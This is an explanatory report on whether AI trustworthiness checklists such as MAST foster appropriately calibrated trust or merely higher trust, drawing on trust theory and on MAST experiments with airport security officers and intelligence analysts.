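# Whether trustworthiness checklists for AI systems support appropriate trust or merely increase it

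## What is the difference between trust, trustworthiness and appropriate trust?

A trustworthiness checklist for AI is a list of desirable properties, such as accuracy, transparency or respect for privacy, against which somebody scores an AI system. The European Commission issued one in 2019 with seven requirements. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a comprehensive template for assessing trustworthiness at an abstract level. Another, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), grew out of the analytic standards of the US intelligence community. Most people who have to decide whether to use an AI system cannot examine it themselves, and a score gives them some basis for deciding. It is less clear whether the score leads them to trust good systems more and bad systems less, or only to trust any system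 with a high score. To answer that, we need to distinguish several things that people commonly call "trust".

### One error rate, two screens

In a hypothetical trial, passport officers compare each traveller's face with the passport photograph, and a program makes the same comparison and shows them its answer. The border agency is testing two such programs, and both get 10 in every 100 pairs wrong. The plain program shows only "match" or "no match". The rich program adds a percentage, a coloured outline around the eyes and jaw, and a note about its training photographs. These extras look the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so they don't help anyone spot an error. The officers still say they trust the rich program more, and they overrule it less often.

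The case is imaginary but plausible. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that much later work builds on, Lee and See (2004) collected a good deal of evidence that surface features raise trust. In one online survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as a quick response, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. In another study, pilots became more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures.

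Four different things are present at the desk:

- **Trustworthiness** is the system's actual fitness for people to rely on it for a stated task, whatever anyone believes about it. The two programs do not differ in this.
- **Perceived trustworthiness** is a person's estimate of that fitness. The officers put the rich program higher.
- **Trust** is a person's attitude that the system will help them reach a goal when something is at risk.
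- **Reliance** is behaviour: the officer follows the program's answer or does not.

Trust, as defined here, involves risk. Someone who already knows the answer to a question loses nothing if the program gets it wrong, so asking whether they "trust" it there is close to meaningless. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) concludes that experiments which ask people this about trivial tasks measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

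Trust and reliance are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. Lee and See distinguish them using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An officer with a long queue may accept answers from a program she distrusts, and an officer who is very confident in his own judgement may ignore a program he thinks well of. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports mismatches in both directions in the literature. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. In one cross-national preprint, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. Questionnaires about trust and logs of behaviour are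 therefore poor substitutes for each other.

Trust and perceived trustworthiness are harder to separate. Everett and colleagues point out that many trust questionnaires also ask about the system's qualities, such as whether it is reliable, and they doubt that researchers can fully separate the two, or even should. Still, an officer can judge a program equally trustworthy on two days but be willing to depend on it only on the day when a mistake would do little harm.

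Some philosophers argue that people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because trust requires a partner capable of good will or of answering to a commitment. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not philosophers agree. In a preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". The dispute matters little for judging checklists, because people have the attitude that a checklist might inflate, whether or not "trust" is the right word for it.

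### Appropriate trust

Both too much and too little trust do harm. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called these two failures *misuse* and *disuse*. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

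The same contrast applies to single decisions, where *over-reliance* means following wrong advice and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice.

Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, which are often frequent because designers forget how rare the target is. In a hypothetical border check, one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, and a program flags 95% of impostors and 2% of honest travellers. Out of 1,000 people, it will flag about 20 honest ones and, nearly always, the impostor. The program classifies about 98% of travellers correctly, but about 95% of its alarms are false. Officers who learn to ignore the alarms have a real reason to do so, but they may let the impostor through as a result.

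Lee and See recommend matching trust to capability, and they describe this match along three dimensions. *Calibration* is how well a person's trust in the automation matches what it can do. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability between systems produces only a small difference in trust. *Specificity* is whether a person's trust is tied to particular functions of the system, and whether it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. An officer who accepts all 100 answers from a program that gets 90 right may know its average accuracy exactly, but he has no *discrimination*, meaning that he relies on its wrong answers as much as its right ones.

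What would an officer need to know to get the fit right? Lee and See sort the relevant information into three kinds.

*Performance* is what the automation does now and has done in the past, such as how many pairs the program gets wrong on photographs like today's. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. If they built it for adults, an officer checking a child's passport ought to know that.

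People also infer one kind of information from another, for instance a sound method from a good record, and trust based on several kinds tends to be steadier than trust based on only one. These inferences can mislead. The coloured outline on the rich program's screen is information about process only if the program used the eyes and jaw to reach its answer, but it looks like such information either way. Lee and See warn that making information available does not by itself produce appropriate trust, and their first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They also allow that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be the better choice, because people can judge it more accurately than a more capable one they can't understand.

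### Warranted trust and lucky trust

Trust can match trustworthiness by accident, so Jacovi and Miller also ask what causes the trust. They treat all trust in AI as trust that the system will keep some *contract*, meaning a stated expectation about its behaviour, such as "it will give the correct answer". Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which means that changing the system's ability to keep the contract would, at least in principle, change the trust.

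Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both better interfaces and better models, but the interface does not improve the predictions. Someone who trusts the model because of its interface would still trust it if its predictions got worse, so the trust is unwarranted even when the model is excellent.

The definition gives researchers a way to test whether trust is warranted. They measure how much people trust the system, then change its real trustworthiness by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with something that is always right. Then they measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far it was warranted.

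The passport desk example shows how this differs from asking whether trust is appropriate. Suppose the rich program gets 90 out of 100 answers right until a faulty update lowers that to 70, with no visible change to the screen. The numbers in the table are invented, and they measure trust crudely, as how many right answers out of 100 an officer counts on.

| What the officer's trust rests on | Trust before the update (90 right) | Trust after the update (70 right) | Appropriate before? | Warranted? |
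|---|---|---|---|---|
| The look of the screen | 90 | 90 | Yes | No |
| A monthly check on pairs with known answers | 90 | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| The same check, read too generously | 98 | 78 | No | Yes |
| A newspaper story about AI failures | 40 | 40 | No | No |

The officer who goes by the look of the screen has the right level of trust before the update, but only by luck. A survey taken that week would not have distinguished her from the colleague who runs a monthly check. After the update she over-relies on the program and has no way of noticing. By contrast, the generous reader's trust rises and falls with the program's reliability, but it is always too high.

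The test is hard to run because trust takes time to adjust. Lee and See report that trust declines gradually after a fault, with the largest effect immediately and smaller effects afterwards, and that it may not recover fully when reliability improves. Liebherr and colleagues likewise cite studies in which people reacted more to a drop in reliability than to a rise. An experimenter who measures trust again before people have seen enough answers could therefore mistake warranted trust for unwarranted trust. Trust may also change less in an experiment that only improves the system than in one that makes it less reliable.

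Jacovi and Miller also distinguish two ways trust can become warranted. *Intrinsic* trust arises when a person understands how the system reasons and finds that it matches their idea of good reasoning. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the system's observed behaviour, which includes test results and the opinion of an expert who has examined it. Extrinsic trust, including trust based on someone else's checklist score, is trust in the evaluation, and it is only as good as the evaluation's ability to fail systems that cannot keep the contract.

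### How people estimate trustworthiness

People can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, compare this to judging a stranger's personality, where an observer notices talkativeness and bright clothes and infers that the person is an extravert. In their conceptual model, adapted from psychological theories of such judgements, a person picks up *cues* connected with a system and combines them into an estimate called perceived trustworthiness. The estimate is accurate only if four conditions hold, and each can fail on its own.

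The cue has to be *relevant*, meaning that it varies with actual trustworthiness. A human-like manner is a popular cue but has little relevance, since a designer can give one to any system, whether good or bad. The cue also has to be *available*. The quality of the training data may matter a great deal, but users often have no access to it. People have to *detect* the cue, which they may not do if it is behind a faint link or they are in a hurry. They also have to *utilise* it, giving it the weight it deserves. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that lay people give a handful of their own experiences more weight than the results of large-scale tests, and that an error early in someone's use of a system counts for more than the same error later.

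In the passport desk example, the failure is one of relevance and utilisation. The officers saw the percentage and gave it weight, but we stipulated that it had no connection with whether the answer was right. It would have been relevant if it had dropped when the answer was wrong. Jacovi and Miller describe a classifier that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, a user can tell which answers to accept, so the classifier becomes more useful to rely on even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Two systems with the same error rate can therefore differ in trustworthiness, and showing users more information can sometimes help them.

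Many cues come from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call these *secondary cues*, and their standard example is a certification label. Such cues save effort because someone else has already examined the system, but they also reflect that person's standards and omissions. A developer may tell a certifier how accurate a system is but not how many of its alarms were false. The certifier may then issue a label based on its own view of what matters, and the end user may take the label as evidence of something the certifier never assessed. Secondary cues can also be deceptive, as in Volkswagen's fraudulent emissions data.

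### Well-placed trust, and a crowded vocabulary

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim for well-placed trust, not more trust. More trust is a gain only where the trusted party deserves it; elsewhere it exposes people to harm they might have avoided. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) report her condition for placing trust well, which is that people must understand what the other party is offering and then be free to refuse it. This requires more than trust that matches the system's trustworthiness. An officer under orders to accept every answer a program gives cannot place her trust well in O'Neill's sense, however good the program is. When Mehrotra and colleagues fit O'Neill's idea into their own scheme, they reduce it to having the right intentions given the system's trustworthiness,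 which largely leaves out the freedom to refuse.

Their review is most useful for showing that researchers disagree about what appropriate trust means. They searched for work published between 2012 and June 2022, found 1,697 articles and kept 65. The most common term was "calibrated trust", in 16 papers, followed by "appropriate reliance" in 8 and "warranted trust" in 6, and researchers often used such terms interchangeably. When researchers did define appropriate trust, the same person's trust could be appropriate under one definition and inappropriate under another.

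Whether the officer's trust is appropriate depends on the definition. He accepts all 100 answers, 90 of them right, and expects about 90 to be right because the screen looks professional. Some authors define appropriate trust as a match between perceived and actual performance, which he achieves perfectly. Others define it as the share of tasks on which a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice, and he scores 90% without judging any of the answers. A more philosophical definition requires justified beliefs about the system, and he has none. A definition from robotics requires people to give the machine the tasks it does better and keep the rest. Whether he meets that one depends on how many pairs he would get right alone.

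Mehrotra and colleagues define trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. They accept that this definition includes beliefs that are correct by luck, and give the example of a shopper who trusts a website to some degree because of its polished design.

In this report, *appropriate trust* and *calibrated trust* both mean trust whose level matches the system's trustworthiness for the task at hand. (Mehrotra and colleagues reserve "calibrated" for trust that has been corrected over time.) *Warranted trust* keeps Jacovi and Miller's meaning of trust that is caused by the system's trustworthiness, and so would fall if the trustworthiness fell. The report separates appropriate from warranted trust because a single definition would hide the case of the officer whose trust is at the right level only by luck. Neither term covers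 discrimination, the ability to tell reliable answers from unreliable ones, which needs its own evidence.

### Trustworthy for what task?

The words "for the task at hand" matter because trustworthiness depends on what a system is being trusted to do. Jacovi and Miller argue that any discussion of trust in AI must make the contract explicit, and they treat each of the European Commission's requirements as a possible contract with its own methods of evaluation. A system can meet the requirement for privacy but fail the one for accuracy. Liebherr and colleagues similarly define a system as trustworthy in a given scenario when it meets the user's requirements for that scenario.

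Schlicker and colleagues define actual trustworthiness relative to the standards of the person doing the trusting. If the standard is "better than I would do alone", a novice may rightly accept a diagnostic system that is 85% accurate, while an expert needs one that is 95% accurate. Trustworthiness can still be independent of what anyone believes if the standard is treated as part of the task, because whether the system does better than a particular expert would alone is a matter of fact, and the expert can be wrong about it.

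The statement of the task should also specify the people and conditions involved. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a melanoma detector that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin. If two patients both require 90% accuracy, the detector meets that requirement for a patient with light skin but not for one with dark skin. They also mention a program for detecting viruses that becomes less accurate as the virus mutates, even though the software hasn't changed.

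How far to trust the alarm-prone passport program also depends on its output. When it raises no alarm, the traveller is almost certainly honest, so it is a reasonable aid for deciding whom to let through. Its alarms are wrong about 20 times in 21, so an alarm may justify a second look at the photograph but not an arrest.

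## What is MAST and how does it score an AI system?

MAST takes nine standards that US intelligence agencies set for their analysts' reports and applies them to AI systems. A rater gives the system one of four ratings on each standard. Most of the ratings depend on what the system tells its user, because the standards were originally designed to judge written reports.

### From analysts' reports to AI systems

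The nine standards come from Intelligence Community Directive 203. The National Intelligence University traces the directive to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a flawed 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress required by law that the intelligence agencies' "analytic tradecraft", or professional methods of analysis, be evaluated, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a later version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. It requires reports to be objective, timely, free of political influence and informed by all available sources. Reports must also meet the nine tradecraft standards, and every agency has to review its own reports against the nine standards.

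*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that different reviewers can apply these standards consistently, that high marks go with good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. Marcoci and colleagues knew of no earlier empirical test. They ran two experiments in which reviewers used the standards to mark answers to reasoning problems. After brief training, the reviewers were more consistent, and their marks agreed better with those of experts who had worked on the problems. Marcoci and colleagues left the third assumption, about accuracy, for a later study.

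A year later, a team in the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, adapted the standards for AI and published them as a checklist in the department's report *AI Phase II* (2019). The team worried about "black boxes", systems whose workings users cannot inspect. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019), some of its members called reliance on them "potentially disastrous".

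*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) is the fullest account of the checklist by its founders. They imagine an intelligence analyst whose AI system sorts through documents, names the main topics and writes summaries. Then they ask what the system or its developers could do "to increase your trust in system outputs". They say they aim to promote more understandable systems and "engender trust in AI outputs".

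Lee and See, by contrast, wanted designers to aim for appropriate trust. But MAST's founders did not want every system to pass. Blasch and colleagues write that a poor rating may keep a system out of use, and that ratings should guide developers' improvements and help purchasers compare products.

### The nine criteria

The table pairs each of the directive's requirements with the matching MAST question, paraphrased from *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024), the main experimental test of MAST.

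| Criterion | What an analyst's report must do | What a rater asks about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe its sources and methods, and how credible they are | How well can it identify the sources and methods behind its results? |
| Uncertainty | Say how likely an event is, how confident the analyst is, and why | How well can it show how uncertain its results are, and explain why? |
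| Distinguishing | Separate information from assumptions and judgements | How well can it separate its results from the data behind them? |
| Analysis of alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes | How well can it find and assess other plausible results? |
| Customer relevance | Address what matters to the reader, and its implications | How well can it give users information and insight? |
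| Logic | Put the main message first and support it with coherent reasoning | How well can it help users understand how it reached its results? |
| Change | Say whether a judgement differs from earlier ones, and why | How well can it help users see whether a result fits earlier analysis? |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgements the information allows, and state them clearly | How well can it make judgements as accurate as the information allows? |
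| Visualization | Use visual material where it makes the message clearer | How well can it use clear and relevant visuals? |

(In the founders' version, logic is "logical argumentation" and change is "consistency".)

Only the accuracy question is directly about whether the results are right. The others mostly concern what the system can show or explain. For example, Blasch and colleagues describe a summarising system that is rated "good" for distinguishing. It states how many reports each summary draws on and links to them. It comes with a datasheet explaining the choice of training data and a model card describing the model's type and assumptions. The system scores poorly on analysis of alternatives because it offers no other topics or summaries, even when the material is noisy or thin.

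### Four levels and a total

The founders adapted their scale from a form that the Department of Homeland Security uses to evaluate human analysis. The levels are 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) and 3 (excellent). A 3 means the system can meet the directive's standard, and a 0 means it provides no information to meet it. In the experiments, Salehi and colleagues numbered the same levels 1 to 4 and added up the nine ratings, so totals run from 9 to 36 instead of 0 to 27.

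Blasch and colleagues filled in scorecards for three existing tools as notional examples, drawing on published user tests. One tool, ACT, links chat messages to objects in surveillance video. It got 3 for accuracy but 0 for analysis of alternatives, which they considered acceptable because people reporting in real time have little time to weigh options. WATCHMAN, a platform for searching and combining many sources, got 2 for accuracy and 3 for most other things. On the 9-to-36 scale, ACT would total 26 and WATCHMAN 34, so WATCHMAN's total is much higher despite its lower accuracy rating. Blasch and colleagues cited no error rate for either accuracy rating. They justified ACT's by saying that users can check its timing, likelihood and accuracy visually, and WATCHMAN's by saying that it provides some narratives from several kinds of source.

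Adding up the ratings gives accuracy one ninth of the weight, so a system with the lowest rating for accuracy and the highest for everything else would still score 33 out of 36. Blasch and colleagues avoid this problem by giving no totals and letting users decide what level is acceptable on each criterion. Marcoci and colleagues had already found, using reports written by people, that the method of combining marks significantly affected how consistent and valid the marks appeared.

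### Rating a face-matching tool

Salehi and colleagues built a test system called Facewise, which compares the photo on a traveller's identity document with a second photo, supposedly taken at the airport, and answers "same" or "different". They made two versions with the same face-matching algorithm. The High-MAST version had features that should earn high ratings, while the Low-MAST version had little more than the task required. The following ratings of the two versions on three criteria, using the 1-to-4 scale, are illustrative, but the features are real.

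| Criterion | High-MAST version | Rating | Low-MAST version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Names the sources of its training images and gives the race and gender of the people in them | 3 | Gives no such information | 1 |
| Uncertainty | Shows a certainty score from 0% to 100%, explains the calculation, and can warn the user when uncertainty is high | 4 | Shows only "same" or "different" | 1 |
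| Accuracy | Shows the certainty score again, with the system's performance on its training data | 3 | Shows neither | 1 |

The High-MAST version scores 10 out of 12 and the Low-MAST version scores 3. The airport security officers who later tried them saw a smaller gap between the two, but still rated the High-MAST version higher on all three criteria.

The High-MAST version gets a higher rating in the accuracy row, even though both versions give the same answer to every pair of photographs and so have the same error rate. A rater who took the accuracy question literally would have to rate them equally. The higher rating comes from displaying information about certainty and performance.

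That error rate also depended heavily on the photographs. The algorithm was right about 95% of the time on test data during development, but only about 56% of the time on the difficult pairs, many of them siblings, that the researchers chose for the experiment. The description of the accuracy features would be the same for both sets of photographs.

Like the percentage in the passport desk example, the certainty score helps an officer only if it drops when the answer is wrong. That depends on how Facewise calculates it. The system measures a mathematical distance between the two photographs, compares it with a threshold fixed during development, scales the gap, and converts the result to a percentage using a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose the threshold is 1.0, the distance is 0.6 and the scaling factor is 0.4 (all invented numbers). The gap is then one scaled unit, which the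 normal distribution converts to about 84%, so the officer sees "same" with 84% certainty.

The 84% shown to the officer measures how far the pair lies from the threshold. It does not mean that 84 out of 100 such answers are right. To find out how many are right, somebody would have to collect many answers with scores near 84% and count the correct ones. The figure might be different for siblings than for strangers. A MAST rater can give a high rating for uncertainty or accuracy without doing this count.

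The same certainty score also affects several criteria. For analysis of alternatives, the High-MAST version shows the probability that the faces are the same and the probability that they are different, both derived directly from the certainty score. These probabilities appear again among its features for customer relevance and logic. The certainty score therefore supports the ratings on five of the nine criteria, and if it is misleading, it can inflate all five.

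MAST treats accuracy this way partly because of the directive, in which ODNI tells analysts to make the most accurate judgements they can and not to avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. Most of the rest of the standard is about clarity. Analysts should convey the message they intend, and be precise about likelihood and timing so that others can assess a judgement's accuracy once they have the necessary information. This is sensible for a forecast about a foreign government, which nobody may be able to check for years, but less necessary for a face-matching tool, which a tester can try the same afternoon on pairs with known answers.

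### Turning the criteria into design targets

The team that built the test systems also turned MAST into a design procedure. Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *PADTHAI-MM*, describe it in ten steps, numbered from 0. (The name stands for "Principles-based Approach for Designing Trustworthy, Human-centered AI using MAST Methodology".)

Step 0 is to talk to the people concerned and find work that an AI system could help with. In Step 1 the designers decide what the system must do, including how many errors they will permit. In Step 2 they decide how much each MAST criterion matters for this work and set a target rating for each. In Step 3 they think of features and estimate what each would add to the ratings, and in Step 4 they combine the features into mock-ups. In Step 5 people outside the design team rate the mock-ups on MAST. In Step 6 the designers compare these ratings with the targets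 and decide which designs to keep.

Step 7 is to build a working prototype. In Step 8, likely users try it on realistic tasks and rate it on MAST. In Step 9, the designers decide whether to finish the system or go back and change it.

The procedure can include error rates at Step 1, but they are not part of the MAST score. A prototype that misses its performance goals should go back for more work even if its MAST ratings are excellent. Cohen and colleagues are slightly less strict about measuring performance against those goals. They say that evaluators "must" collect MAST ratings of the mock-ups, but only "highly" encourage measuring how much a prototype improves its users' decisions.

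The team tried the procedure on READIT, a system that summarises documents for intelligence analysts. They wanted one version to be rated "excellent" on every criterion and the other "fair". The first design summarised social media posts. For Step 5, 43 people recruited online watched a recorded walk-through of one of the two versions and rated it, but could not use it themselves. The ratings met the team's goals. But feedback from participants and the project's partners suggested that the design would not work as a functional or credible prototype, so the team redesigned READIT around news reports. MAST ratings can therefore reach their target even when the raters have never used the system, so they do not measure how often it is right.

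Using one list as both the design target and the test changes what a high rating means. If developers have never heard of MAST, a high rating may reveal something about how they work. If they picked their features from the list, it mainly shows that raters recognised those features. The recognition was also fairly easy in the experiments, because each question appeared with a description of the matching feature. (Developers who know the test may also add features just to score well on it.)

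Salehi and colleagues anticipate this criticism. They reply that the raters had no stake in the result because they did not help design the systems or MAST. They also argue that a first validation has to start with systems that differ by design, to check whether the tool distinguishes them. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of whether people can use MAST to distinguish a system with many such features from one with few. The experiment does not show that the features deserve a high rating. To show that, the researchers need to compare the ratings with something outside the list, such as the number of faces that officers match correctly.

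Cohen and colleagues treat MAST as the intelligence community's own definition of trustworthy AI. A system with high ratings is then trustworthy by definition, and the only thing left to test is whether designers can reliably produce such systems. This report uses "trustworthy" to mean actually fit for a task, and a highly rated system could still be unfit.

### What the criteria reward and what they leave out

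Blasch and colleagues acknowledge that only some of their standards measure what a system can do, and that others may refer to supplementary documents, such as datasheets, or to things that the user or the data owner should do. Facewise clearly addresses the standards mostly by providing information. The main exception is the High-MAST version's useful ability to detect expired documents and digitally altered photographs. The designers counted this under "distinguishing", but it fits that criterion only loosely, because the criterion is about separating results from the data behind them.

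No criterion requires an error rate measured where people will use the system, or a test of robustness, meaning whether the system still works when conditions change, for instance when it gets a new camera or someone tries to fool it. The detailed goals for the first READIT design do include a document explaining how the system might react in unfamiliar settings and how to reduce the risk of bias, but a developer could meet that goal by writing the document.

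The criteria also omit harm. Facewise gets credit for disclosing the race and gender of the people in its training images, but a rater does not have to check whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The criteria do not distinguish between wrongly delaying a traveller and letting an impostor through.

The best defence of the list is that people in the field chose it for their own work. Salehi and colleagues argue that the intelligence community is more likely to accept MAST because it came from practitioners. Cohen and colleagues add that general guidelines are often too abstract to design from. They cite a study of designers who used Google's guidebook on AI, found it not specific enough to their fields, and made up their own benchmarks for trustworthiness.

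The defence is strongest for the kind of system MAST's founders had in mind. An analyst who receives a machine-written summary often has no error rate for that kind of question, so she has to judge the summary on its merits. Sources, alternatives and a clear distinction between data and inference let her check the work, and she would want the same from a human colleague. The High-MAST version of READIT, for example, lets her open the original documents and compare them with the summary. An airport officer looking at photographs of two brothers gets much less help from the names of the image collections used to train Facewise.

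## What did the tests of MAST find?

People who used a High-MAST system generally rated it higher on MAST and trusted it more than people who used the Low-MAST version, but they did not do measurably better work. Salehi and colleagues ran the test twice, once with airport security officers using Facewise and once with intelligence analysts using READIT. They acknowledge that they did not check whether anyone's trust matched the system's performance.

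Salehi and colleagues compared MAST ratings with established questionnaires about trust to assess *construct validity*, the degree to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. ASU News' *Trust, but verify*, a 2023 article from Arizona State University about the airport fieldwork, gives a more ambitious aim, which is to test whether MAST "effectively measures the trustworthiness of AI systems". A comparison with trust questionnaires cannot establish this, because it can only show that MAST follows people's opinions of a system, and those opinions may be wrong. Salehi and colleagues know this, and they complain that some practitioners treat high trust as if it were high trustworthiness.

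Two of MAST's founders, Erik Blasch and James Sung, were among the authors, and the Department of Homeland Security paid for the research.

### The airport officers

The team recruited 152 officers at airports in Phoenix, San Diego and Las Vegas. They dropped six for very slow responses or very low accuracy, which left 73 officers for each version of Facewise. The team assigned officers to the versions at random.

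Each officer watched a short demonstration, answered quiz questions about it, and then compared 80 pairs of faces in about half an hour, roughly the length of a real shift at the document desk. At least half the pairs were difficult. The officer gave an unaided judgement, then saw the system's answer and made a final decision. To create a sense of risk, the instructions said the previous agent on the assignment had failed and lost rank. The officers knew the system could be wrong, but not how often.

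Afterwards, participants filled in all the questionnaires in the same sitting, including MAST and two measures of trust. The Jian questionnaire has 12 items about trust in general, such as "I can trust the system" and "The system looks deceptive". The Chancey questionnaire has 15 items that separately cover performance, process and purpose, the three kinds of information that Lee and See described.

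| Measure | High-MAST | Low-MAST | Gap in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 0.96 | below .001 |
| Trust, Jian (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.39 | .023 |
| Trust, Chancey (1 to 7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.21 | .188 |
| Perceived benefit (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.01 | 0.37 | .031 |
| Perceived risk (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 3.10 | −0.39 | .021 |
| Credibility of results (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.23 | 0.06 | .712 |
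| Correct decisions | 77% | 75% | 0.27 | .097 |
| Seconds per decision | 13.3 | 11.3 | 0.43 | .010 |

A standard deviation measures how widely individual officers' scores spread around the average. The fourth column shows each gap divided by the standard deviation, calculated from the published figures, so that the measures can be compared. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the version made no difference. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if p is below .05.

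The High-MAST version got significantly higher ratings on all nine criteria, and the gap in the total was large. The gap in trust was less than half that size and was significant on only one of the two questionnaires. Salehi and colleagues suspect that the wording explains the disagreement. The Jian questionnaire mixes favourable and unfavourable statements, while the Chancey questionnaire has only favourable ones, and earlier research suggests that unfavourable statements draw more varied answers. They call for more research into why two questionnaires meant to measure the same thing gave different results. Until then, the claim that MAST features raise trust rests on one questionnaire in this experiment, with some support from the officers' views of risk and benefit.

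The table is weak evidence that the features raised trust but not accuracy. With 73 people in each group, a difference must be about 0.33 standard deviations to count as significant. The difference in trust (0.39) is just above that threshold and the difference in accuracy (0.27) is just below it, so the experiment can't show that the features affected trust more than accuracy. The published figures are compatible with anything from a slight loss of accuracy to a gain of about four and a half percentage points. The observed gain was two points, or between one and two extra pairs out of 80.

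The effect on speed is clearer. At the average speeds in the table, officers would take about 15 minutes to process 80 travellers with the Low-MAST version and nearly 18 with the High-MAST version. An airport might accept the delay if accuracy really improved. The officers rated the two versions about equally for usability and reported similar engagement with the task, so the extra trust probably didn't come from one version being more pleasant to use.

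### Did the officers think the High-MAST version was more accurate?

The results differed depending on how participants were asked about accuracy. On MAST's accuracy criterion, the High-MAST group gave an average rating of 2.82 out of 4, significantly higher than the Low-MAST group's 2.42. The two groups hardly differed on the credibility questionnaire, which asks more plainly, "How accurate do the results of the system appear to be?", and also asks how believable they appear.

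The credibility answers were more accurate, since both versions ran the same face-matching algorithm. Salehi and colleagues suggest that the groups gave similar answers because they had seen similar errors.

The most likely reason for the higher MAST rating is that each question appeared beside a description of the system's features. An officer who has just read that the system displays its certainty and its performance on the training data has good reason to rate its accuracy highly, even if its answers seemed no better.

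The results for explanations were similar. MAST's logic criterion asks how well the system helps users understand how it reached its results, and the High-MAST version scored 2.97 against 2.07. On the process part of the Chancey questionnaire, which covers people's grasp of how the system works, the scores were 4.68 and 4.52 (p = .472). The results could differ because the two sets of questions aren't identical. But if the explanations had given the officers a much better understanding of Facewise, we'd expect some sign of it outside MAST.

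The descriptions may have affected trust. Salehi and colleagues list MAST first among the questionnaires. If the officers answered them in that order, the Low-MAST group read nine accounts of their system's limits, including that it could not tell whether an ID had expired, just before reporting how much they trusted it. The High-MAST group read nine accounts of what their system offered. Some of the difference in trust could then come from the questionnaire itself, and that part would not appear among officers who used Facewise at work and never saw a MAST form.

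The officers also rated the Low-MAST version, which had few features, more generously than the founders' definitions allowed. It gave no indication of uncertainty, so it should have got the lowest level for that criterion, but its average was 2.32, above "fair". The officers seem to have used the scale as an ordinary one from poor to excellent.

### The intelligence analysts

READIT is closer to what MAST's creators had in mind, but its test was much smaller. The team recruited 25 analysts from the Department of Homeland Security, and two dropped out because of scheduling conflicts. The remaining analysts all took part remotely, eleven using the High-MAST version and twelve the Low-MAST version.

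The analysts had about an hour to search news reports from a fictional city, Vastopolis, for signs of a terrorist plot. They then wrote a 250-word summary naming the type of attack and the group behind it. The researchers had planted false leads among the news reports. Two researchers scored each summary from 1 to 5 according to how much of it matched the true plot and how much followed false leads. They agreed on about 74% of the scores and used the lower score when they disagreed.

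| Measure | High-MAST | Low-MAST | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9 to 36) | 27.8 | 19.9 | .002 |
| Trust, Jian (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 4.42 | .119 |
| Trust, Chancey (1 to 7) | 4.57 | 3.73 | .135 |
| Purpose items of the Chancey questionnaire | 4.09 | 2.77 | .013 |
| Credibility of results (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.44 | .033 |
| Report score (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 3.33 | .505 |

The gaps in trust are larger than in the airport experiment, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but with so few analysts a gap has to be nearly 0.9 standard deviations to be significant. Only the purpose items, which Salehi and colleagues interpret as belief that the system can help with the task despite its errors, showed a significant gap. The experiment is therefore inconclusive about the effect on trust.

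The report scores are even less conclusive. The Low-MAST group scored half a point higher on average, but the margin of error extends from about two points in its favour to about one point in favour of the High-MAST group, so this result doesn't show that the extra features harm analysis. Cohen and colleagues report that the High-MAST group took about ten minutes longer on average, though Salehi and colleagues found no significant difference in response time.

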